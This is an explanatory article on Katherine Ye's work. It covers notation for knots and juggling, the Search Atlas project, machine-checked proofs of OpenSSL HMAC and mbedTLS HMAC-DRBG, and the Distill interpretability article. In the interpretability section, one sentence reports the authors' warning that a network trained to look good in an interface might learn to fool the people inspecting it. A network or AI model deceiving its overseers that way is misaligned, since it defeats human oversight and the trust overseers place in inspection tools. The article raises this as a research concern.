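# Katherine Ye's work on verified cryptography, interpretability and mathematical diagrams

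## Katherine Ye's career and interest in notation

Katherine Ye is a computer scientist who has published in three fields. As a student at Princeton University, they worked in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. They proved properties of cryptographic code using Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. In 2018 they co-authored "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" in the online machine-learning journal Distill. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. At Carnegie Mellon University, they were first author of the paper on Penrose, a system that draws diagrams from typed mathematical statements. Penrose uses domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages each made for one kind of task.

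Ye is also interested in notation, particularly in how people write down things that are hard to describe and how doing so affects their thinking. In *The Edges of Representation*, an episode of the podcast Future of Coding, Steve Krouse asked Ye how the work began. Ye answered that programming research has two sides: verification, where the problem is more or less fixed, and design, which is much more open-ended. They thought it had been good to learn rigour from verification before taking up design in graduate school.

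### Career

Ye's senior thesis at Princeton, dated April 2016, was on verifying a pseudorandom number generator. Andrew Appel and Matthew Green advised it. Krouse also lists affiliations with the Recurse Center (a retreat for programmers in New York), MIT's computer science laboratory CSAIL, and Distill at Google Brain, but gives no dates for them. The work at MIT led to a 2017 paper with Adam Chlipala and others on proof assistants and language design.

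Most of the later dates come from a copy of Ye's home page at Carnegie Mellon. Keenan Crane, who works on geometry and computer graphics, and Jonathan Aldrich co-advised Ye's doctorate, in collaboration with Joshua Sunshine. Ye was in the fifth year of the doctorate when they last updated the page, and its newest item is from April 2021, so they probably started in 2016. They had support from the US National Science Foundation, a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship (announced in February 2019), a Google Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship and an ARCS Foundation Fellowship. In 2021 they were a research fellow at the Center for Arts, Design, and Social Research, a nonprofit, according to Gizmodo's *Search Atlas Shows How Google Results Differ Around the Globe*.

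According to Ye's home page, they were on leave for the 2021–22 academic year and referred speaking invitations to the rest of the Penrose team. This is the latest information on record, and it is unclear whether Ye finished the doctorate or where they have worked since.

### Knots

Ye's interest in notation goes back at least to studying at Princeton. In 2015, while still a student there, Ye gave a talk on the mathematics of knots at Strange Loop, a programming conference in St. Louis. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string, and two knots are the same if one can be pulled into the shape of the other without cutting it. Tables order knots by the smallest number of crossings needed to draw them flat, which is three for the simplest knot, the trefoil.

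What drew Ye in was a boast. John Conway had remarked that a predecessor took six years to list 54 knots of a certain type, and that with Conway's own notation the job took an afternoon. Ye told Krouse that they wanted to understand how this could be, proposed a talk on it, and learned to their dismay that the conference had accepted and they would now have to master the subject. Ye, in *Strange loops*, the abstract of the talk, undertook to list every knot of up to seven crossings twice over, in Conway's notation and in Clifford Dowker's, and to compare the two. (The abstract calls Dowker a predecessor of Conway. Dowker's scheme has nineteenth-century roots, but it reached print in 1983, some years after Conway's.)

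Dowker's notation comes from a walk along the string. As KnotInfo's *DT Notation* describes the procedure, the walker starts anywhere between crossings and numbers each crossing on reaching it, counting 1, 2, 3 and so on. The string passes through every crossing twice, so each crossing gets two numbers, always one odd and one even. The notation lists only the even partners of 1, 3, 5 and so on. In the trefoil, 1 goes with 4, 3 with 6 and 5 with 2, so the knot is written 4 6 2. Anyone can apply the method to any drawing, but it is an inefficient way to find all the knots. Five even numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, and many of these either describe no possible drawing or repeat a knot already on the list.

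Conway built knots out of tangles, which are pieces of knotted string with four loose ends. The simplest tangle is a row of twists, which he wrote as the number of twists. To combine two tangles, one flips the first across a diagonal and sets the second beside it. Joining the loose ends completes the knot. In this notation the trefoil is 3, and the next knot in the table, which has four crossings, is 2 2. For every knot with up to seven crossings, the digits add up to the number of crossings, so one can search for these knots by listing the sums that give that number.

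For five crossings, for example, the only candidates are 5, 3 2, 2 3 and 2 1 2, because a string that begins or ends in 1 untwists into a shorter string. The string 2 3 is 3 2 read backwards and gives the same knot or its mirror image, which the tables do not count separately. The string 2 1 2 produces two linked loops, so it is not a knot. That leaves 5 and 3 2, which are the only two knots with five crossings. The same procedure gives three knots for six crossings and seven for seven. Checking four strings instead of 120 orderings makes it more plausible that the work took an afternoon.

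This gain involves a trade-off, which was one of the things Ye promised to discuss. From eight crossings on, plain strings of digits no longer cover every knot, so Conway had to add more symbols and a set of basic shapes, whereas Dowker's walk works unchanged.

### The syllabus, and a notation that found new tricks

After the talk, Ye began to treat knots as a metaphor for anything that is hard to describe, and collected examples in an online syllabus on how notations influence thought. Ye was not teaching a class. They told Krouse that they made the syllabus because, to their surprise, nobody else had. It covers Conway's knots, quantum mechanics, dance, short stories by Jorge Luis Borges and Ted Chiang, and papers on the usability of programming languages. It also includes paintings in which the artist Channa Horwitz precisely specified the timing of a kinetic sculpture that nobody ever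 built, as well as failed notations, such as the dance notations that most dancers never learn to read.

Juggling is the clearest example of how a notation can reveal new objects. In the mid-1980s, several groups of jugglers independently invented the same notation for tricks. Ye included an account by one of the inventors, the British mathematician Colin Wright. Each throw is written as the number of beats until the juggler throws that ball again. The ordinary three-ball pattern is 3 3 3, or 3 for short.

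In the string 4 4 1, the balls are thrown on beats one, two and three and return on beats five, six and four. They land one at a time, so a juggler can keep the pattern going. In 4 3 2, the first ball returns on beat five (1 + 4), and so do the second (2 + 3) and the third (3 + 2). All three balls arrive at once and the pattern fails. The digits of both strings average 3, the number of balls, and a juggler can tell that only one string works by doing the addition, not by looking at them. A juggler can therefore write out all the short strings, cross out those that fail, and learn the rest, whether or not anyone has ever juggled them.

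Wright and friends did something close to this. When they arranged the tricks they knew by their notation, they found gaps in the pattern that corresponded to tricks nobody they met had seen. Jugglers spread these tricks around the world within months. Wright conceded that no one could be certain the tricks were new, since there was no written record from before the notation.

### What notation does to thought

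Ye told Krouse that the syllabus is about how notation can change the way people think, "not necessarily improving it or augmenting it as one might suspect". Krouse compared this to the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, that the language people speak shapes what they think. Ye was not sure the comparison held, because that hypothesis is about natural languages. They added that a culture's habits of thought also influence the notations it designs.

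The juggling notation supports this caution. Wright traced the search for it to Mills' Mess, a trick in which the arms weave across each other, which Wright could not find a way to write down. The resulting notation records only the timing of throws, so Mills' Mess is written as 3, the same as the plain pattern every beginner learns. A juggler who explored tricks only through the numbers would find 4 4 1 but miss Mills' Mess.

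Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *How Notations Evolve*, found the same thing across many more histories, from chemistry and physics to music, sign language and juggling. Inventors build in the features they consider important, and whatever they leave out becomes hard to express and easy to forget. Labanotation, a system for writing dance, took its layout from sheet music. It records a single dancer's movements well but neglects where dancers stand in relation to one another. Zhang and colleagues also give evidence for Ye's second point, that culture affects notation. Robert Recorde's equals sign competed for a long time with a symbol of Descartes's. Mathematicians tended to choose according to how near they lived to Descartes, and according to one historian, Leibniz's prestige settled the matter. Because Zhang and colleagues compare published histories, they can show that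 such patterns recur but can't measure how much a notation changes what any one person is able to think.

Krouse had a more ambitious hope for a language in which concepts and notations match one to one. Ye doubted that such a language was possible or ideal, and said that a one-to-one match is only one of many interesting properties. Natural language offers many ways to say the same thing, and Ye thought that ambiguity, humour and delight come from this variety.

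Their first argument against the possibility was that some concepts belong to many domains at once. The trefoil knot is a fair example, although Ye did not use it here. One school writes it as 4 6 2 and another writes it as 3. A mathematician who gave up the first notation would lose a method that works on any drawing, and one who gave up the second would lose a quick way to list knots.

Krouse then narrowed the proposal to a single language, and Ye asked whether 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 would be different things in it. Krouse wanted them to be the same. Ye replied that the language would then need normal forms, a standard way of writing each thing to which all other ways reduce, and that Krouse was facing a basic question of programming-language theory, when two expressions are equal. Ye also warned that the plan might amount to solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program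 can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no program can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing, so none can reduce all equivalent programs to one form. This rules out the plan for a general programming language, but not for small languages. In school algebra, for example, one can fix an order for the terms and store x + 1 and 1 + x identically, much as Krouse suggested.

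Ye saw another limit to symbols, telling Krouse that manipulating them gives the rigour many purposes require but can leave a person with no idea why the result is true. Ye, who was trained in formal proof, considered it almost more important that other people can understand a result and build on it than that it is correct. Their example was Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory, which they likened to a monument that people stare up at. Ye admitted that they had not tried to read it.

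### Search Atlas

In the same conversation, Ye used the phrase "software as rhetoric", taken from the magazine The New Inquiry, to describe how an idea gains force when a working program comes with it. A later project of theirs, *Search Atlas* (Ochigame and Ye, 2021), fits that description well. It presents a tool that shows how Google's results differ across parts of the world. Ye and Rodrigo Ochigame, then a doctoral student in the history and anthropology of science at MIT, are credited with equal contributions.

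The user types one query and sees three columns of results side by side, each showing what Google would return in a different place. Gizmodo reported that users could choose from more than a hundred local versions. Vice's *This Tool Shows How Google Changes Its Search Results Around the World* reported that Ochigame and Ye collected the results with a third-party scraper, a program that copies data from web pages. The tool was still in private beta in mid-2021.

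An image search for "God" returned Christian pictures in Europe and the United States, images of Buddha in Asia, and Arabic script around the Persian Gulf and in North Africa. For Tiananmen Square, the British and Singaporean versions returned pictures connected with the 1989 massacre, and the version set to China sunny tourist photographs. Queries on how to combat climate change returned policy proposals in Germany and more urgent material on subjects such as rising seas in Mauritius and the Philippines. Ye posted the results for the annexation of Crimea. In Russia they dealt with the effect on the Russian Federation, in Ukraine with occupation, and in the Netherlands with European sanctions.

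A Google spokesperson told Wired, whose report Gizmodo relayed, that the tourist pictures appear when the search engine infers that someone wants to travel, and that the results for "God" differ because of how the word translates. The second explanation has some merit because Search Atlas varies language as well as place, according to Leiden University's *Rodrigo Ochigame*, and a translated query will match different pages even if the ranking method is identical everywhere. The Chinese results also call for caution, because China has blocked Google since 2010 and few people there would see them. According to Vice, Ochigame and Ye picked topics likely to show the greatest geopolitical differences. Their examples prove that large differences exist, but a handful of chosen queries cannot show how common such differences are in everyday searches.

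These objections don't defeat Ochigame and Ye's main argument, which doesn't depend on anyone having meant to hide anything. They wrote that "information borders" leave each user with a partial view, and attributed these borders to local law, commercial interest and the attempt to be locally relevant. Ochigame argued that any way of quantifying relevance builds in moral and political priorities. That principle runs through Ochigame's other work, and MIT News' *Searching for multiplicity, in computer science and daily life* traces it partly to their research on Cuban library systems designed to make marginalised views visible. Ye emphasised power more. In a July 2021 post that Gizmodo Australia reproduced, they described search results as the product of struggles between the state, corporations and academia. They complained to Vice that even people who think critically about technology overlook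 search because its dominance goes unquestioned, and called Search Atlas a very small first step towards challenging that dominance.

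## Verified cryptography at Princeton

A cryptographic program can pass every test and still be insecure. The clearest examples are pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long output that should look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Other programs make secret keys from that output. An attacker who can predict the output can work out the keys, even if the output passes every statistical test and the programs that use it work normally.

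Ye, Green and colleagues describe two failures of this kind in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017). In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed a line from the cryptographic library OpenSSL to silence a warning. Some new keys then had only roughly 33,000 possibilities (about 15 bits of unpredictability), few enough for an attacker to try them all. The generator stayed broken for two years. The other failure was in Dual EC, a generator that the US standards agency NIST published. Whoever chose one of its constants could recover the generator's internal state from a little of its output, and many people suspect that the National Security Agency did so. Intruders exploited the weakness in Juniper's network devices from 2012 to 2015.

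Debian's code departed from a sound design, but a program could follow the Dual EC design perfectly and still be insecure. A proof of security therefore has to show both that the code matches its functional specification, which states precisely what output it must give for each input, and that any program matching the specification is secure. Ye worked on both parts as a student in Andrew Appel's group.

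### The OpenSSL HMAC proof

The group's first joint result with Ye concerned HMAC, a standard way to compute a keyed authentication code from a hash function. Two people who share a secret key k can use it to detect forged messages. The sender attaches the code for message m, and the receiver computes it again and compares. The formula is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, here SHA-256, which turns a message of any length into 256 bits. HMAC first brings the key to a length of 64 bytes. The symbol ⊕ combines the key bit by bit with one of two fixed constants, opad and ipad, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. So HMAC hashes the message with one variant of the key, then hashes the result with the other.

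In *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC* (2015), Lennart Beringer, Adam Petcher, Ye and Appel proved that OpenSSL's implementation of HMAC is correct and secure. They used three systems that work inside the proof assistant Coq.

The first system, the Foundational Cryptography Framework, handles security by expressing it as a game in which an attacker sends messages to a sealed box and reads the replies. The box contains either HMAC with a secret random key or a random function, which gives a fresh random reply to each new message and the same reply to a repeated message. At the end the attacker answers yes or no. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the chances of a "yes" in the two cases. If no feasible attacker has more than a tiny advantage, HMAC is a pseudorandom function.

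Beringer and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage against HMAC is at most the sum of three other advantages, all against parts of SHA-256. The first attacker tries to distinguish SHA-256's inner step, the compression function, from a random function. The second looks for two messages with the same keyed hash. The third tries to distinguish the compression function from a random function when its key and input swap roles and the attacker can alter the key in known ways. Nobody knows how to prove that these three advantages are small, so the researchers assumed that they are.

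The second system, the Verified Software Toolchain, is used to verify the C program. For each C function, the user writes down what memory must contain before the function runs and what it will contain afterwards, then proves that the code takes memory from the first state to the second. For HMAC, the proof shows that the output area ends up holding exactly the value in the functional specification, with the key and message unchanged. It also shows that the program never accesses memory outside its own area, which rules out buffer overruns.

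Processors run machine instructions, not C, so a compiler bug could still break a program whose C source has been verified. The third system, CompCert, is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy with a Coq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source does.

The three proofs can be combined only if their definitions match. If the security proof and the C proof used descriptions of HMAC that padded the key differently, for example, both proofs could be correct and the program could still be insecure. The two proofs did use different descriptions. The cryptographic one worked on strings of bits with an unspecified hash function, while the one for the C proof followed NIST's standard and worked on bytes with SHA-256. Ye (2016) states in *The Notorious PRG*, their senior thesis, that they proved the two descriptions equivalent, with help from Beringer. This equivalence proof took about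 4,000 lines of Coq, while the security proof took 377.

The link was so long partly because of details such as padding. SHA-256 pads every message to a multiple of 512 bits, and the security argument requires that two different messages never become the same padded message. A simple translation from bits to bytes broke this rule, because different bit strings can become the same bytes when their lengths aren't multiples of eight. Beringer and colleagues restricted the theorem to messages made of whole bytes, the only kind the C program accepts. The original pencil-and-paper proof of HMAC's security covered the matter in one sentence.

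With the equivalence proved, Coq can combine the results into a single theorem about the assembly code. It can also link the C proof to the compiler, because both use the same formal definition of C. An error in a description in the middle of the chain would make a proof on one side of it fail, so readers don't have to check those descriptions. They do have to trust the descriptions at the two ends, including the definition of security and the model of the Intel processor, as well as Coq's own checker.

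The verified code was a simplified form of OpenSSL 0.9.1c, which was already 16 years old. Daniel Bernstein, and separately Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, had also argued that guarantees based on this type of security definition mean little in practice because they ignore what an attacker can compute in advance. Beringer and colleagues conceded that this "may well be true", but replied that a better definition would require changing only two parts of the chain, the definition itself and the security proof.

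### How HMAC-DRBG works

HMAC-DRBG is a NIST-standard generator that uses HMAC to stretch a short random seed into a long random-looking output. Hoang and Shen cite a survey in which 37.0% of the implementations validated by NIST's programme supported HMAC-DRBG.

Its secret state has two parts, a key K and a block V, each 256 bits long when the hash function is SHA-256. A program that wants n blocks of output makes one call to the generator, which proceeds as follows:

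1. Replace V with HMAC(K, V) and output the new V. Repeat until there are n blocks.
2. Replace K with HMAC(K, V ‖ 0), where 0 stands for a byte of zeros.
3. Replace V with HMAC(K, V), using the new K.

Each output block is the input for the next. The extra byte in step 2 makes that step's input longer than any HMAC has received under the old key, so it can't match an earlier one. Ye and colleagues praised this choice because it simplified their proof. If the caller supplies optional extra data, the generator also mixes that into the state.

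### The hybrid argument

The proof must show that an attacker who sees all the output can't tell it from truly random bits. The attacker chooses the number of calls and the blocks per call in advance, and the proof assumes that K and V start out truly random.

Comparing the real generator with pure randomness in one step is difficult, because each call inherits its state from the one before. The proof instead goes through a series of imaginary generators, called hybrids, and changes one call at a time. Ye illustrated this with three calls:

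| Hybrid | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 (real) | HMAC | HMAC | HMAC |
| H0′ | random function | HMAC | HMAC |
| H1 | random bits | HMAC | HMAC |
| H1′ | random bits | random function | HMAC |
| H2 | random bits | random bits | HMAC |
| H2′ | random bits | random bits | random function |
| H3 (ideal) | random bits | random bits | random bits |

H0′ is the same as H0 except that the first call uses a random function instead of HMAC. An attacker that could tell H0 from H0′ could be used to tell HMAC from a random function. The attacker's advantage is therefore no more than the advantage against HMAC, which the 2015 proof had already bounded.

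H1 replaces the random function in H0′ with fresh random bits. The two behave identically unless an input repeats, when the random function gives the same output again. In a call that requests n blocks, the inputs that could repeat are at most n + 1 random blocks. If each block has b bits, each pair matches with probability 1/2ᵇ. There are fewer than (n + 1)² pairs, so the chance of any repeat is at most (n + 1)²/2ᵇ.

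The same two steps work for the second call and the third. The order matters because a call with random bits also passes a random K and V to the next call, so that call starts in the same position as the first.

Step 3 of the generator complicated this scheme because it uses the new key before the call has ended. A single call therefore involves two keys, so a proof can't simply replace a single HMAC per call. Ye moved step 3 to the beginning of the following call and proved that this doesn't change the output.

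The gains from all the calls add up. If there are q calls and ε is the largest advantage against HMAC at any step, then

|Pr[yes | real] − Pr[yes | random]| ≤ q × (ε + (n + 1)²/2ᵇ)

Ye and colleagues considered an attacker running a million one-gigahertz processors for a year, which amounts to fewer than 2⁷⁸ steps. If the best attacks on SHA-256 are brute-force searches, ε is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻¹⁷⁷. They took n = 10 and a cautious block length of 128 bits, so the term added to ε is 121/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹²¹, and the total is very nearly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The standard allows up to 2⁴⁸ calls before the generator needs a new seed, and multiplying by that number gives 2⁻⁵², about one in 4.5 quadrillion. Using the full 256-bit blocks would hardly change the result, since nearly all of it comes from ε.

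Coq helped because most of these steps look obvious on paper, which makes mistakes easy to miss. Ye reported that it is easy to lose track of whether a list of n calls has n hybrids or n + 1, and that the lemmas can't be proved with the wrong number. A typing error that returned an old V in place of a new one also made a lemma unprovable until they found it. Working in Coq also led them to notice that each hybrid has a different attacker against HMAC, which is why ε has to be the largest of several advantages.

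### From the thesis to the 2017 paper

Ye's thesis covered only the second claim, the security of a simplified specification. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, one of the thesis's advisers, devised the proof on paper. Petcher proved the case of a single call in Coq, and Ye extended the proof to many calls with a changing state. The thesis's conclusion that the generator was "mostly formally verified" is more accurate than its abstract, which describes the proof as machine-checked. A later chapter lists 22 lemmas that Ye still had to prove in Coq. Ye had finished the four hardest and was confident of the others.

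The 2017 paper, with Ye as first author, completed the security proof and added the first claim, which covers the C code of HMAC-DRBG in mbedTLS, a library for secure internet connections. According to the thesis, Naphat Sanguansin had proved in a separate Princeton project that this code matches a functional specification. Sanguansin is a co-author of the paper, along with Green, Beringer, Petcher and Appel. As with HMAC, the group proved that two specifications were equivalent. The paper doesn't record who did which of the later parts.

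The security proof was about 4,500 lines long and took five person-months, and the C proof was about 10,200 lines long. Because HMAC-DRBG calls HMAC, the group could reuse the 2015 result. The theorem therefore covers mbedTLS's generator combined with OpenSSL's HMAC.

In 2008, Shoichi Hirose had published a proof that HMAC-DRBG is secure. Ye's thesis described it as covering only one call to the generator, but the 2017 paper credits Hirose with proving the full generator secure. The paper added a machine-checked proof that applied to code in use. Ye and colleagues found Hirose's six-page proof hard to verify because it described several steps as "easy to see" or as following "directly".

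### What the proofs assume

The largest gap in the proof concerns the seed. NIST's procedure starts with a fixed, publicly known K and V and feeds in the seed as a message. Real seeds aren't uniformly random, so HMAC would have to turn them into a uniformly random state while using a known key. The existing proofs that HMAC can do this require a random key. Ye and colleagues proved that mbedTLS carries out the procedure correctly, but they had to assume that the resulting state is random. They argued that NIST would have had to address the problem if it had required a machine-checked proof before publishing the standard. Even a complete proof wouldn't protect against a bad seed from the hardware.

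HMAC's strength depends on the three assumptions about SHA-256. The group called them uncontroversial but warned that better attacks might exist. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who adjust their requests in response to earlier output. In her thesis, Ye imagines an absurd generator that reveals its key after three requests for seven blocks each, which an attacker could discover only by experimenting. The group replied in the 2017 paper that in typical uses attackers don't control the size or number of requests.

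Neither theorem covers side channels, such as computation time or power use, from which an attacker may infer a key. The group answered that their programs are ordinary C, so other people's tools for finding such leaks still work on them. That is a fair reply about timing, but one of their edits shows how a leak can fall outside the theorem. The mbedTLS code wipes a block of memory after its last use and marks the block so that the compiler won't skip the wiping. The group removed the marking because the toolchain couldn't handle it.

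### "The End of History?"

The Princeton proofs began with an existing program. Ye also co-wrote *The End of History?* (Chlipala, Delaware et al., 2017), which lists its eight authors alphabetically. The paper describes the opposite approach, using a Coq library called Fiat to derive a program from its specification.

In Fiat, a specification is the set of all acceptable results. One example specifies the sum of any even number and any odd number. Each step of the derivation may narrow the set but never add to it. One step might fix the even number as 4 and another the odd number as 3, leaving a program that returns 7. Coq checks every step, so a poor choice can lead to a slow program or a dead end, but not to a wrong answer.

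A more useful example is a filter for network traffic, which first has to decode each packet. The programmer describes only how to encode a record as bits, for instance the length of a list, then a piece of text, then the list. The specification of the decoder is "the record whose encoding is this string of bits". A script then applies proved rules one after another to derive the decoder. The decoder reads the length first, and the rule for reading a list later uses that length.

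Chlipala and colleagues argued that libraries like this could replace domain-specific languages. Programmers would describe what they want a program to do in whatever notation suits the subject, and all the notations would translate into the same logic. The researchers presented Fiat as a prototype and acknowledged that their paper was more speculative than usual. Ye still went on to work on domain-specific languages in Penrose.

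### A flaw outside the theorem

NIST also claims that HMAC-DRBG is backtracking-resistant, which means that someone who steals K and V still can't tell earlier output from random bits. Woodage and Shumow showed in *An Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90A Standard* in 2018 that this claim is false when the caller supplies no extra data. Ye's thesis had given a proof sketch of the claim on paper, and the 2017 paper said that extending the Coq proof to it "should be straightforward".

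The reason is that step 3 leaves V equal to HMAC(K, last output block). A thief who has K and V can therefore check a guess at that block by computing HMAC. Ye had argued that V looks random because it is the first thing HMAC computes with a fresh key, but that is true only for someone who doesn't have the key. The flaw doesn't affect the machine-checked theorem, in which the attacker sees only output. It does support Ye's case for machine checking, since Coq would not have accepted a proof of the false claim. Woodage and Shumow also proved that, with extra data in every call and under an idealised model of the hash function, HMAC-DRBG withstands theft of its state and recovers once it has a good new seed.

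In April 2026, Biggers (2026), in *[PATCH 34/38] crypto*, proposed that the Linux kernel work around the flaw by adding 32 bytes of random data to every request, as Google's library BoringSSL already did. Biggers considered the attack fairly benign, because it can confirm a guess but doesn't reveal any output.

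## Ye's part in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability"

The Princeton proofs compared a program with its specification, which is impossible for the inside of a neural network because nobody writes a specification for it. Training determines the values of millions of numbers, and researchers then have to work out what the network's parts do and how to show this to people. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) attempted both for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes such as "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". They wanted to combine feature visualization, attribution and matrix factorization, which researchers had mostly studied separately, in interactive displays. Ye was the sixth of the paper's seven authors.

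### The cube of activations

GoogLeNet processes an image in layers. Each hidden layer, meaning one between the image and the answer, runs the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. This produces a cube of numbers, with two axes for position and one for the channel. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one neuron responds. If a channel detects floppy ears, a high activation at some position means that the network has found something like a floppy ear there.

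Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or channel, so people can see what it responds to. Attribution estimates how much one part of the network or its input contributed to an output. Because a layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, too many for a person to inspect, matrix factorization sorts them into a few groups that tend to be active together. The program has to calculate new groups for each image.

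Feature visualization also provided a notation. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a Google post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, pointed out that without it a display can show only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". The article's displays replace the number with a picture, and Olah and Ian Johnson named the resulting list of pictures a semantic dictionary. Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in how long or droopy the ears are, and a single label would merge them. Other patterns, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water, have no common name. The idea is close to Ye's interest in things that are hard to describe, but Ye is not credited with it.

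### Who did what

The list of contributions at the end of the article has one sentence on Ye: "Katherine prototyped early interfaces for spatial attribution." It doesn't describe what the prototypes looked like or how much of them was kept.

Alexander Mordvintsev made the first demonstrations in 2015. Chris Olah extended them in early 2017 and added attribution. Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with design help from Shan Carter, and Johnson built a diagram of how groups of neurons connect from layer to layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert were the main programmers of Lucid, the software library used to make the pictures, and Olah wrote most of the code for attribution and matrix factorization. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote the text, with significant input from Johnson and Carter.

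### How spatial attribution works

The usual way to display attribution in 2018 was a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. Olah and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little by itself, that its value changes with the brightness of the photograph, and that a saliency map covers only one class at a time. They therefore applied attribution to positions in the hidden layers, where one can ask whether the floppy ear at a certain position mattered to the answer. This is more useful than asking whether a pixel's colour mattered.

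For each channel at the position, the calculation multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class rises as that activation rises. The product estimates the channel's contribution to the score, and the sum of these products is the attribution for the position.

Suppose a layer has only three channels, with activations (2, 1, 0) at some position, and that the gradients for "Labrador retriever" are (0.5, −0.2, 1). Then the attribution is

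(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 1) = 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8

The first channel supports the answer and the second counts slightly against it. The third has the largest effect per unit of activation, but its activation at this position is zero, so it contributes nothing. Repeating the sum at every position gives a heatmap for the whole layer. Because the heatmap shows only totals, a position where two channels contribute 5 and −5 looks the same as one where every channel contributes zero.

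One of the Lucid notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, gives real figures from the same kind of sum. It divides a layer's response to a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups of neurons, ordered from left to right across the image. The two leftmost groups each added about 3.75 to the "Labrador retriever" score and slightly lowered the "tiger cat" score. The two rightmost groups lowered the Labrador score by 0.5 and 2.1 and raised the cat score by 1.2 and 0.8.

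The method also works between two hidden layers. The program replaces the class score with the strength of the activation at one position in the later layer and calculates how much each position in the earlier layer contributed to that activation. A viewer can then trace an ear in a late layer back to the edges and textures the network built it from.

GoogLeNet's pooling steps complicate this. Max pooling looks at a small window of neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest activation in each channel, so the gradient goes entirely to the position of that activation. If a window contains the activations 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a gradient of 1 arrives, the four positions receive 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the second activation might have been the largest in a slightly different image. In GoogLeNet this produced noise and checkerboard patterns in the heatmaps. Olah and colleagues instead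 divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, which gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in this example, and then cancelled the remaining checkerboard. The heatmaps became easier to read but less faithful to the network's computation, because they attribute influence to activations that max pooling had discarded.

In the published interface, the viewer sees the photograph beside grids for several hidden layers. Each cell contains a picture of what the network detected at that position and is sized by the strength of the activation. A coloured overlay summarises the attribution to all 1,000 classes. When the viewer points at a cell, a legend lists the classes it supports most, and the other layers darken except where they connect to that cell.

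A companion display adds up the same products over all positions for each channel, which shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not where. Each way of adding loses either the position or the kind of detector, and showing every neuron separately would overwhelm the viewer. As a compromise, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses matrix factorization to group neurons, since a group can preserve both.

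### Doubts about the displays

Olah and colleagues devoted a section of the article to whether people should trust these displays. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single picture would mislead. They suggested showing several pictures for such a neuron, or replacing single neurons with combinations that have clearer meanings. They also argued that a detector can be useful without being flawless. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but they didn't know why, so the displays might work less well on other networks.

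Ye and her co-authors were more worried about attribution, because recent studies had found many of the methods unreliable. Attribution is difficult when parts of a network interact. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, and therefore equals 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so each activation gets an attribution of 6, and the attributions add up to twice the score. Removing the activations one after the other doesn't solve the problem, because whichever is removed first gets credit for the whole score. They replied that neighbouring layers have an almost linear relationship, so this problem hardly arises between them, and that attribution from high-level features to the output had been fairly consistent in their experience. The first point is sound as far as it goes, but the second is an impression for which they gave no measurements.

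Ye and her coauthors hoped that people could inspect how a network reaches its decisions and give feedback, which developers could use to train the network to make the right decisions for the right reasons. But they also cautioned that a network trained to look good in an interface might learn to fool the people looking at it. The article offers no solution beyond a call for care and more research.

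"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" ends with the hope that interpretability will enable meaningful human oversight and help to build safe AI systems. Since Olah and Satyanarayan wrote the text, this is weak evidence of what Ye thinks. A web search finds no public statement by Ye on AI safety, risk or governance, and neither the home page nor the interview with Krouse mentions these subjects. The closest statement is Ye's criticism of Google's dominance, made in connection with Search Atlas, but it is about search engines.

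### Attribution and neurons since 2018

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's history by the questions researchers asked. Attribution methods came from asking why a network made a particular decision, while feature visualization came from a later effort to learn how a network solves a whole class of problems. The Distill article used both, explaining one photograph at a time with detectors that were supposed to mean the same thing in every photograph.

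By 2025 the doubt about mixed neurons was widely shared. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that networks don't divide naturally into neurons. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This was a more ambitious version of the 2018 suggestion to look for cleaner combinations of neurons.

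Research in 2026, all of it on language models, has partly restored the case for using neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers set the other neurons to their average values. This set of neurons was as compact as the best results from sparse autoencoders.

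Arora and colleagues also found the neurons by multiplying activations by gradients, but they adjusted the gradients first, much as the Distill team had done for pooling. They held the network's nonlinear steps fixed and halved the gradient wherever two signals multiply. In the example above, that gives each activation an attribution of 3, for the correct total of 6. The adjusted gradients worked better than integrated gradients, a popular method that averages gradients over many steps between a baseline and the real input. The resulting circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, the problem that led the Distill team to matrix factorization.

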